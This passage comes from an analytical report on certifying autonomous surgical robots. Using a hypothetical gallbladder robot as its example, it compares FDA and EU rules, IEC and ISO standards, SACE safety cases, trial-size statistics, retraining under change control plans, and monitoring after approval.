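A separate FDA proposal for grading the risk of generative AI medical devices would also suit surgical robots. The agency issued a discussion paper on 18 August about assessing the risk of these devices, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposal as grading risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

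The second axis would correct the main weakness of the autonomy levels, which is that they rank Senhance's camera movements the same as AquaBeam's cutting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but has asked the FDA to refine them. Its examples range from software that informs patients to systems that can start a clinical order, and a robot that cuts by itself would fall beyond the upper end of that range. It is unclear whether the FDA would count a robot such as SRT-H, whose upper network produces instructions in ordinary language, as generative AI.

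### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has 22 rules for assigning devices to class I, IIa, IIb or III. The da Vinci is in class IIb. Under Rule 22, an active therapeutic device is in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators, which analyse the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock is needed.

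An autonomous surgical robot could fall under that rule. A robot that detects arterial bleeding and pinches the artery is quite similar to a defibrillator, while one that only cuts along a line drawn by the surgeon is not. A robot that identifies the cystic duct and clips it falls in between, because it isn't obvious that recognising normal anatomy counts as diagnosis. Autonomy can therefore raise a device's class in Europe, as it can in the United States, but in Europe the manufacturer has a written rule to argue about.

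The class affects how closely the notified body examines a device. For class IIb devices of this kind, it reviews the technical documentation of a representative device from each group of similar products. For class III, it reviews the documentation of every device, and the manufacturer must normally run a clinical investigation. The manufacturer of a class III device must also publish a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance, which would let outsiders see some of the evidence.

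The notified body checks a robot of any class against the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. A device with software must perform repeatably and reliably, and its design must remove or reduce as far as possible the risks from a single fault. The requirements do not mention levels of autonomy, recovery plans or records of decisions.

Current requirements set a fixed order of preference for reducing risk, which discourages leaving difficult decisions to the surgeon. The manufacturer must first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a manufacturer could build in a check that traces the duct and looks for a fork before every cut, a notified body applying this order should not accept a sentence in the manual telling surgeons to watch carefully instead.

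The AI Act will add duties for surgical robots that use AI. The Act defines AI as software that infers its outputs from its inputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A conventional bone-milling robot may therefore fall outside the Act. The Act would clearly cover a neural network, and it would probably cover a planner that reasons from logical rules, like the one built by Ginesi and colleagues. The notified body would check compliance with these duties during its ordinary assessment of the device, so the manufacturer would not need a second certificate.

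Two of the Act's articles apply to default behaviours, recovery plans and checks. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For a robot whose jaws surround a duct, this should mean more than cutting the power. The article also requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and degree of autonomy. This is somewhat less strict than the continuous supervision that the 2024 ICRA workshop announcement attributed to the Act.

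Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Manufacturers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", or by another method. These plans are close to Fiazza and Fiorini's recovery plans, but the article does not require plans for particular complications or limit how long the robot may take to adjust them.

Like the logging duty, these duties start in August 2028, unless the Commission first limits them because medical device law already gives equivalent protection. That would be hard to argue for a robot's decisions, since the device regulation's fault requirements were written for components. The Commission had already proposed going further in December 2025, with a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act with far fewer direct duties. If that became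 law, the stop requirement and the logging duty might never apply directly to a surgical robot.

### What the technical standards cover

Manufacturers do not have to follow technical standards, but doing so is the usual way to satisfy a US reviewer or a European notified body. Five documents matter most for an autonomous surgical robot, though one is a technical report that offers only guidance.

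IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, covers basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety concerns direct physical hazards such as electric shock, heat and moving parts. Essential performance is a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it were lost or deteriorated beyond limits the manufacturer specifies. For the gallbladder robot, it could include keeping the pull on the duct below 1 newton. If the manufacturer also named "clips the correct duct" as essential performance, it would have to specify a limit for that and show that the robot stays within it.

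The standard's single-fault rule covers only a small part of what Fiazza and Fiorini ask for, because most of the error cases in the earlier gallbladder example involved several signals. A damaged cable that disables both the camera and a jaw sensor can still count as a single fault, because one failure causes both problems. The rule does not cover independent faults that happen to occur together.

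Other parts of IEC 60601-1 partly address recovery and independent checks. The team must be able to free the patient quickly and safely if the equipment breaks down or loses power. The da Vinci has a tool for this, which opens its jaws by hand. For equipment run by software, the standard lists redundancy and diversity (using dissimilar components for the same job) among the design options to consider where appropriate. An independent check is a form of diversity, but the manufacturer decides whether it is appropriate.

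IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023, adapts the general standard to robotically assisted surgical equipment. It covers the robot together with its instruments and the other devices it works with. It is the most specific standard for the arm and its movements, including uncommanded ones, but it does not set out how to judge a robot's choice between two ducts.

The technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017), is the source of the four functions behind the autonomy levels. It helps a manufacturer describe who does what. For instance, the robot may generate the clip positions and the surgeon select them. This description is a good starting point for an assume-guarantee contract, but the report sets no pass criteria.

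ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, prescribes a process for managing risk. In outline, a manufacturer would identify clipping the main bile duct by mistake as a hazard, estimate how often the robot might do it and how badly that would harm the patient, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it would add a control, such as the test for a fork, and verify that the control works. It must then consider whether the control creates new risks, such as those from false alarms.

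This process could lead a conscientious manufacturer to adopt all four items and another to adopt none, since the standard leaves the acceptance criteria and the choice of controls to the company. Probability is especially hard to estimate for learned software, because nobody can calculate how often a network will misread anatomy that was not in its training data. When a probability cannot be estimated, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to list the possible consequences and work from those. AAMI TIR34971, a US technical report from 2023, gives advice on applying the standard to machine learning.

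The software standard IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, assigns software to class A, B or C according to the harm that a failure could cause. The software that moves a surgical robot's scissors would normally be in class C, since a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. For class C, developers must document the requirements, architecture and detailed design, test the units and the whole system, control versions and follow up problems. Drafts of a second edition replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, which would change little for software already in the strictest class.

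A neural network can meet much of IEC 62304 without becoming easier to judge, because the required documents and unit tests cover its code, not what it learned in training. The standard is more useful for the ordinary software around the network. If the manufacturer specifies that the scissors must not close before three clips are in place, developers must implement that rule, test it and keep it traceable through later versions.

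### The four items compared with the rules

In the table, "partly" means that an instrument covers some of an item, or would lead to it only if the manufacturer chose that safeguard. No entry is marked "required" because no instrument requires an item in the form that Fiazza and Fiorini gave it. The AI Act comes closest overall, but its duties are not yet in force.

| Instrument | Default behaviours | Recovery plans | Independent checks | Audit logs |
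|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approval routes | Partly: reviewers examine hazards, but no general rule demands a ranked list | Absent: no general rule demands them | Absent: manufacturers must validate software, but not with a second method | Absent: FDA guidance recommends logging security events, not decisions |
| FDA draft guidance, 2026 | Absent: excludes autonomous robots, though some advice may carry over | Absent: same exclusion | Absent: same exclusion | Absent: same exclusion |
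| EU Medical Device Regulation | Partly: design must limit risk after a single fault | Absent: no duty to prepare for complications | Absent: reliability required, but no second method | Absent: incident reports only |
| EU AI Act | Partly: a stop must lead to a safe state | Partly: backup plans are one option | Partly: redundancy is optional and need not be independent | Partly: events, but not rejected alternatives |
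| IEC 60601-1 and IEC 80601-2-77 | Partly: safe after a single fault, but not every combination | Partly: the team must be able to free the patient | Partly: diversity is a design option | Absent: no record of decisions |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Absent: guidance without requirements | Absent: same reason | Absent: same reason | Absent: same reason |
| ISO 14971 | Partly: if chosen to control a risk | Partly: if chosen to control a risk | Partly: if chosen to control a risk | Absent: records cover risk management, not each operation |
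| IEC 62304 | Partly: developers must test any they specify | Partly: developers must test any they specify | Partly: developers must test any they specify | Absent: records cover development, not each operation |

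## Testing, safety cases and changes after approval

A certifier might still be unsure whether to approve a gallbladder robot that has all four features. The evidence would include a computer search through the default rules, measured recovery times, the number of wrong labels that the independent check blocked, and incidents that investigators reconstructed from the log. These results have no common unit, so the certifier needs a way to combine them into one judgement.

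### A safety case for the gallbladder robot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of York's eight-stage method for building one. The manufacturer defines where and when the machine will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, and specifies how the machine must behave to stay safe. It turns that behaviour into requirements and then a design, looks for new failures that the design introduces, plans for operation outside the defined conditions, and finally verifies the result. Findings at any stage can require the manufacturer to return to an earlier one.

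The operating conditions need to be defined at the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" but forget that some sensors cannot detect translucent walls. For the gallbladder robot, "adults with gallstones" would be too coarse, because it covers both patients with clearly visible ducts and patients whose ducts are buried in inflamed fat.

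In SACE, a hazardous scenario combines a situation with a decision. For example, a robot is about to clip a tube, fat hides the junction of the ducts, and the robot decides that the tube is the cystic duct. This form suits autonomous robots because it can describe accidents in which no component is broken.

The top claim for the gallbladder robot might be that it is sufficiently safe to clip and cut the cystic duct and artery in adults having a planned operation, with a surgeon supervising. SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Suppose the definition includes clipping the main bile duct in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations. The four items then supply the supporting claims:

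| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In every listed error condition, the robot reaches a state that stays safe until the team can take over | Model checking of the rules; bench tests of all 128 cases; surgeons' review of each response |
| For every foreseeable complication, the robot or the team recovers before the patient comes to harm | Timed trials on perfused organs; timed handover drills |
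| The independent check blocks at least 95% of wrong duct labels before a clip closes | 200 cases that the network labelled wrongly, of which the check blocked 190 |
| Outsiders can reconstruct the robot's decisions from its log | Staged incidents and replayed decisions |

The weak link is the third claim. If the network mislabels the duct in 1% of operations and the check blocks 95% of those errors, the robot clips the wrong duct in 0.5 of every 1,000 operations, which is half the limit. But suppose that none of the 200 cases came from inflamed patients. In those patients, the network might be wrong 5% of the time and the check might block only 70% of the errors, which gives 15 wrong clips per 1,000 operations. If one patient in ten is inflamed, the overall rate is

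0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.95 per 1,000

or almost twice the limit. The other three claims could all be true and the robot would still be too dangerous, because a wrong label triggers no default behaviour or recovery plan, and the log only helps afterwards.

SACE marks points like this in the diagram of the argument, and the manufacturer must separately justify confidence in the evidence there. The manufacturer could collect cases from patients with inflammation or exclude such patients from the claim. If it excludes them, SACE requires evidence that the robot recognises when it is outside its permitted conditions and remains safe there. A rule about which patients to book for the robot would not be enough, because surgeons may discover severe inflammation only once the camera is inside the patient.

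A safety argument can follow the SACE method and still be wrong. SACE leaves machine-learning components to a companion method, AMLAS, and does not cover safety management after the machine enters service, even though its top claim covers the machine's whole life. Experience with this kind of guidance is also limited. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, acknowledged that its related objectives for autonomous systems were based more on theory than on practice.

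### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the robot handles thousands of variations in anatomy, timing and movement | Whether real tissue behaves like the model |
| Fault injection | Whether defaults, checks and alarms respond to a known fault | How often the fault occurs, or what happens in a fault nobody thought of |
| Tissue outside the body | Whether the robot can see, grip and cut real tissue | Its response to bleeding and breathing, unless the testers reproduce them |
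| Live animals | Its response to bleeding, breathing and living tissue | Its performance on human anatomy and disease |
| Supervised operations on people | How the robot, team and patient interact | The rate of rare failures, unless the trial is very large |

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch the response. They choose what fails, when and for how long. For example, they might cut the camera picture for 0.4 seconds while a clip is half closed. Timing matters because the rules in the earlier example treated each phase of the operation as a single case. Triggering each of the 124 error cases at ten different moments would take 1,240 runs, or about 103 hours at five minutes each.

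Engineers can also inject an error by swapping the network's labels, so that the main bile duct is labelled as the cystic duct, and see whether the independent check blocks the clip. This tests the connection between the check and the robot, but it probably overstates how well the check will perform. The injected error usually falls on an ordinary picture in which the fork is easy to trace, while the network's own errors tend to occur in pictures that are hard for the check too.

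Before the robot operates on a patient, its software can run during operations by human surgeons and mark where it would place each clip. Independent surgeons can then judge the marks. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment", which Arnold & Porter describe as running a device in live clinical work without affecting care. Shadow trials could cover thousands of patients, including those with inflammation, with no added surgical risk. They can't show how the robot responds to the results of its own movements, because the human surgeon keeps the instruments in sensible positions throughout.

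In a supervised trial on people, the surgeon's interventions can hide the robot's failures. If surgeons take over in 30 of 3,000 operations and no patient is injured, the trial is evidence that the robot is safe with those surgeons watching. Surgeons who know they are in a trial may watch more closely than a surgeon who has seen the robot succeed 200 times. The trial plan should therefore specify beforehand which takeovers count as failures, and surgeons outside the trial should review the logs and videos to classify each takeover.

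### How many operations are enough

If a robot fails with probability p in each operation, and the operations are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The SRT-H gallbladder robot succeeded in all eight trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31). For a large number of trials n without a failure, the upper limit is close to 3/n.

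| Failure rate to rule out | Operations needed with no failure | Operations needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Thirty hospitals that each performed 100 robotic gallbladder operations a year could complete the 2,995 operations in about a year. But a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would probably fail the trial, because it has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure. The manufacturer needs either a much safer robot or a larger trial that allows some failures.

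The calculation also assumes that the trial patients resemble future patients and that the software stays the same throughout. Three thousand operations on patients without inflammation provide almost no evidence about patients with inflammation, who would need a separate trial if the same limit applied to them.

Evidence from before the trial can reduce the number. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, apply Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new observations, to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs wind turbines. One of their formulas, with operations in place of hours, is

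r = (n₀ / (n₀ + n)) r₀ + (n / (n₀ + n)) (k / n)

where r₀ is the failure rate expected from earlier evidence, n₀ is the number of operations that this evidence is worth, and k is the number of failures in n new operations. Suppose simulations and tissue trials suggest a rate of 1 in 2,000, and the certifier treats them as worth 2,000 operations. After 1,000 new operations without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 3,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer has reached the target with a third of the operations.

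The risk is that the earlier evidence was too favourable. If the robot's true failure rate in patients is 1 in 500, it has about a 14% chance of completing the short trial without a failure and winning approval, compared with about 0.25% for the full trial.

Zhao and colleagues warn that when nobody has observed a failure, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior belief. Their method for such cases needs only a limited statement from experts, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000", and calculates the range of estimates across every prior belief consistent with it. The result still depends on the experts' confidence. After 1,000 operations without a failure, the highest estimate is about 1 in 7,200 if the experts are 90% sure, and about 1 in 2,600 if they are only 50% sure. These estimates are expected rates, not 95% limits.

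A certifier could reasonably grant credit for earlier tests only if their results have correctly predicted those of later tests. If the simulator predicted the failure rate in the tissue trials, and the tissue trials predicted the rate in animals, there is some reason to trust the next prediction. The credit should start small because results from simulated and physical robots have differed widely.

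### Certifying parts and examining the whole robot

A certifier can judge the robot from its parts, using proofs, component tests and an argument that connects them. Alternatively, the certifier can judge the robot by its overall performance, more like a trainee surgeon, who takes examinations and practises under supervision before receiving a licence.

Surgeons do not prove their safety statistically either. A surgeon who does 100 gallbladder operations a year would need 30 years to complete 3,000. Licensing works partly because examiners know enough about people to expect that a trainee who has done 50 ordinary operations well will notice when the 51st looks strange and call for help. A neural network with the same record may label a strange duct with complete confidence. As Fisher and colleagues pointed out, an examination for robots therefore has to test many abilities that examiners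 take for granted in people.

The FDA raised the idea of examining devices this way in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (software that produces new content such as text or images). The paper is not even draft guidance. It proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers its ideas would need.

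The paper assesses risk on two axes, independence and severity of harm. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the independence axis has four positions: giving information, directing somebody to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Because severity also counts, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

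The FDA is also considering a higher risk grade for measurements that users cannot verify, even if the device only provides information. This seems right for duct labels, because a surgeon who can't check a label may cut the wrong structure.

The proposed examination has two parts. "Benchmarking" resembles a board exam, with standard tests of the device's safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, meaning how well its abilities hold up across the conditions it is likely to meet. According to the law firm WSGR, devices that carry out several steps by themselves would undergo additional tests. "Clinical confirmation" resembles supervised practice and could range from a review of past cases to a randomised trial. The FDA would examine the finished device, including its safeguards and user interface, not just the AI model. The agency also asks whether it should sometimes assess the human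 and the AI as a team, which would suit a supervised robot well.

One reason for this approach, MedTech Dive reports, is that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Outside organisations might keep some test data secret so that manufacturers could not train their devices to pass. But the examination for a surgical robot would need physical stations with moving and bleeding tissue, which are much harder to standardise than a file of questions.

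RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Fiazza and Fiorini take a similar position on surgical robots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to consider hospitals' experience of using AI in complex clinical work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

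In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the most useful criticism for a certifier. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device manufacturers already do. More importantly, the paper does not explain how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. An examiner who requires a robot to identify ducts "reliably" still has to decide whether one error in 100 or one in 10,000 is acceptable, and in which patients.

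The two approaches tend to miss different failures:

| Failure | Certification by parts and proofs | Certification by demonstrated competence |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety rules conflict at an unusual angle | Likely to find it | Likely to miss it |
| Camera and jaw sensor fail together during a cut | Finds it if the fault model includes the combination | Likely to miss it, because it is rare |
| The network confuses two ducts in inflamed fat | Likely to miss it, because nobody can specify the picture | Finds it if enough test cases are inflamed |
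| The surgeon stops paying attention after two hours | Likely to miss it | Finds it only in long tests of the whole team |
| A patient has anatomy that nobody considered | Misses it | Misses it, unless such a patient happens to be in the trial |

For the gallbladder robot, proofs should cover distances, forces and the order of steps, while examinations should cover the recognition of anatomy. Neither can replace the other, since a robot could pass every anatomy examination and still have a fatal conflict in its stopping rules. The last row supports the earlier rule that the robot should stop before any cut it has not confirmed to be safe.

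### When the manufacturer retrains the robot

A certificate covers the robot that the certifier examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely unchanged, so significant changes generally require a new submission. This creates the same difficulty for learned software that Gumbs and colleagues saw in the European rules.

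In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and how the changes could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, once the duties in the EU's AI Act apply, changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and that the original assessment covered will not count as substantial modifications.

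For the gallbladder robot, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the labelling network on more recordings from the same type of camera. It should not allow the manufacturer to add a different type of camera or a new group of patients, or to remove the requirement that the surgeon approve each clip position. Removing that requirement would raise the robot from autonomy level 3 to level 4.

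Retraining the labelling network would affect the evidence in the safety case unevenly:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Model checking of the default rules | Still valid if the rules and fault signals are unchanged |
| Proof that instruments stay out of marked zones | Still valid, provided the network does not draw the zones |
| Share of wrong labels that the check blocks | Measure again, because the new network makes different mistakes |
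| Confidence cut-off for asking the surgeon | Recalculate with fresh examples |
| Fault injection | Repeat wherever the network's output or timing affects the response |
| Failure-free operations on patients | Start a new count, with limited credit for the old one |
| Audit log | Test that it identifies the new weights; keep the old weights for earlier operations |

A manufacturer that retrained the network every three months could never finish a year-long trial of 3,000 operations on one version. It would have to argue that each version was similar enough to the previous one for some of the earlier evidence to apply, which carries the same risk as other uses of prior evidence. This is a practical reason to keep the rules and checks separate from the network, since the evidence for them still applies after the network is updated.

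A better average score is not enough to justify releasing a new version. Suppose the old network mislabels 100 of 10,000 recorded ducts and the new one mislabels 60, but the old network labelled 25 of those 60 correctly. Surgeons should examine those 25 before the release, because they may share a feature, such as a duct crossing an artery, that the new network handles worse. Yee and colleagues' retrained networks also had a lower average error but produced more dangerous movements.

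If a robot's software relies on an AI model that another company runs and updates, the robot's behaviour can also change without its manufacturer doing anything. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter. For a surgical robot, the simplest solution is to keep a frozen copy of the model and refuse automatic updates. A robot that keeps learning during use would be harder still to certify, because there would be no fixed version to test. As of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device with continuous learning, according to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet.

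### Monitoring after approval

Even a robot that never changes can become less safe if hospitals start to use it on sicker patients or fit different cameras. The discussion paper, which WSGR summarises, suggests three ways to detect this. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after specified events, independent clinicians could review samples of real cases, and software could look for gradual changes in the patients, the data or the device's performance.

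Counting injuries alone is a slow way to detect an increase in risk. Suppose a robot injures the main bile duct in 1 of every 1,000 operations, and a change in its patients doubles the rate. A hospital that performs 100 operations a year would expect one injury every five years instead of every ten, too few to reveal the change. If all hospitals together perform 10,000 operations a year, they would expect 20 injuries instead of 10. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more injuries a year would have about an 84% chance of detecting the change, and would go off by chance in about 5% of normal years. But by the end of that year, about ten additional patients would have been injured, and some bile duct injuries cause symptoms only later.

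Frequent warning signs can reveal a change sooner than rare ones. If the independent check normally blocks 2% of proposed clips on the duct and the share rises to 4%, there will be about 20 blocked clips after only 500 operations instead of 10. The audit log already contains these figures, as well as the number of times surgeons overrode the robot. They still need interpretation, since overrides may fall because the robot has improved or because surgeons have stopped checking it.

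Hospital and manufacturer groups disagree about how much monitoring the law should require. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA for risk-based standards that manufacturers would have to meet after a device enters use, and named model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) among the dangers. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, opposes universal requirements and wants to rely on existing quality rules.

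The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. It is much harder to justify for a surgical robot than for software that drafts reports, because monitoring may reveal a problem only after the robot has cut several bile ducts.

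A monitoring plan also has to specify what happens when a figure crosses its limit. For the gallbladder robot, 16 blocked clips in 500 operations could automatically suspend its permission to propose clip positions. Surgeons would then mark every position themselves, at autonomy level 2, until independent reviewers had examined the cases.
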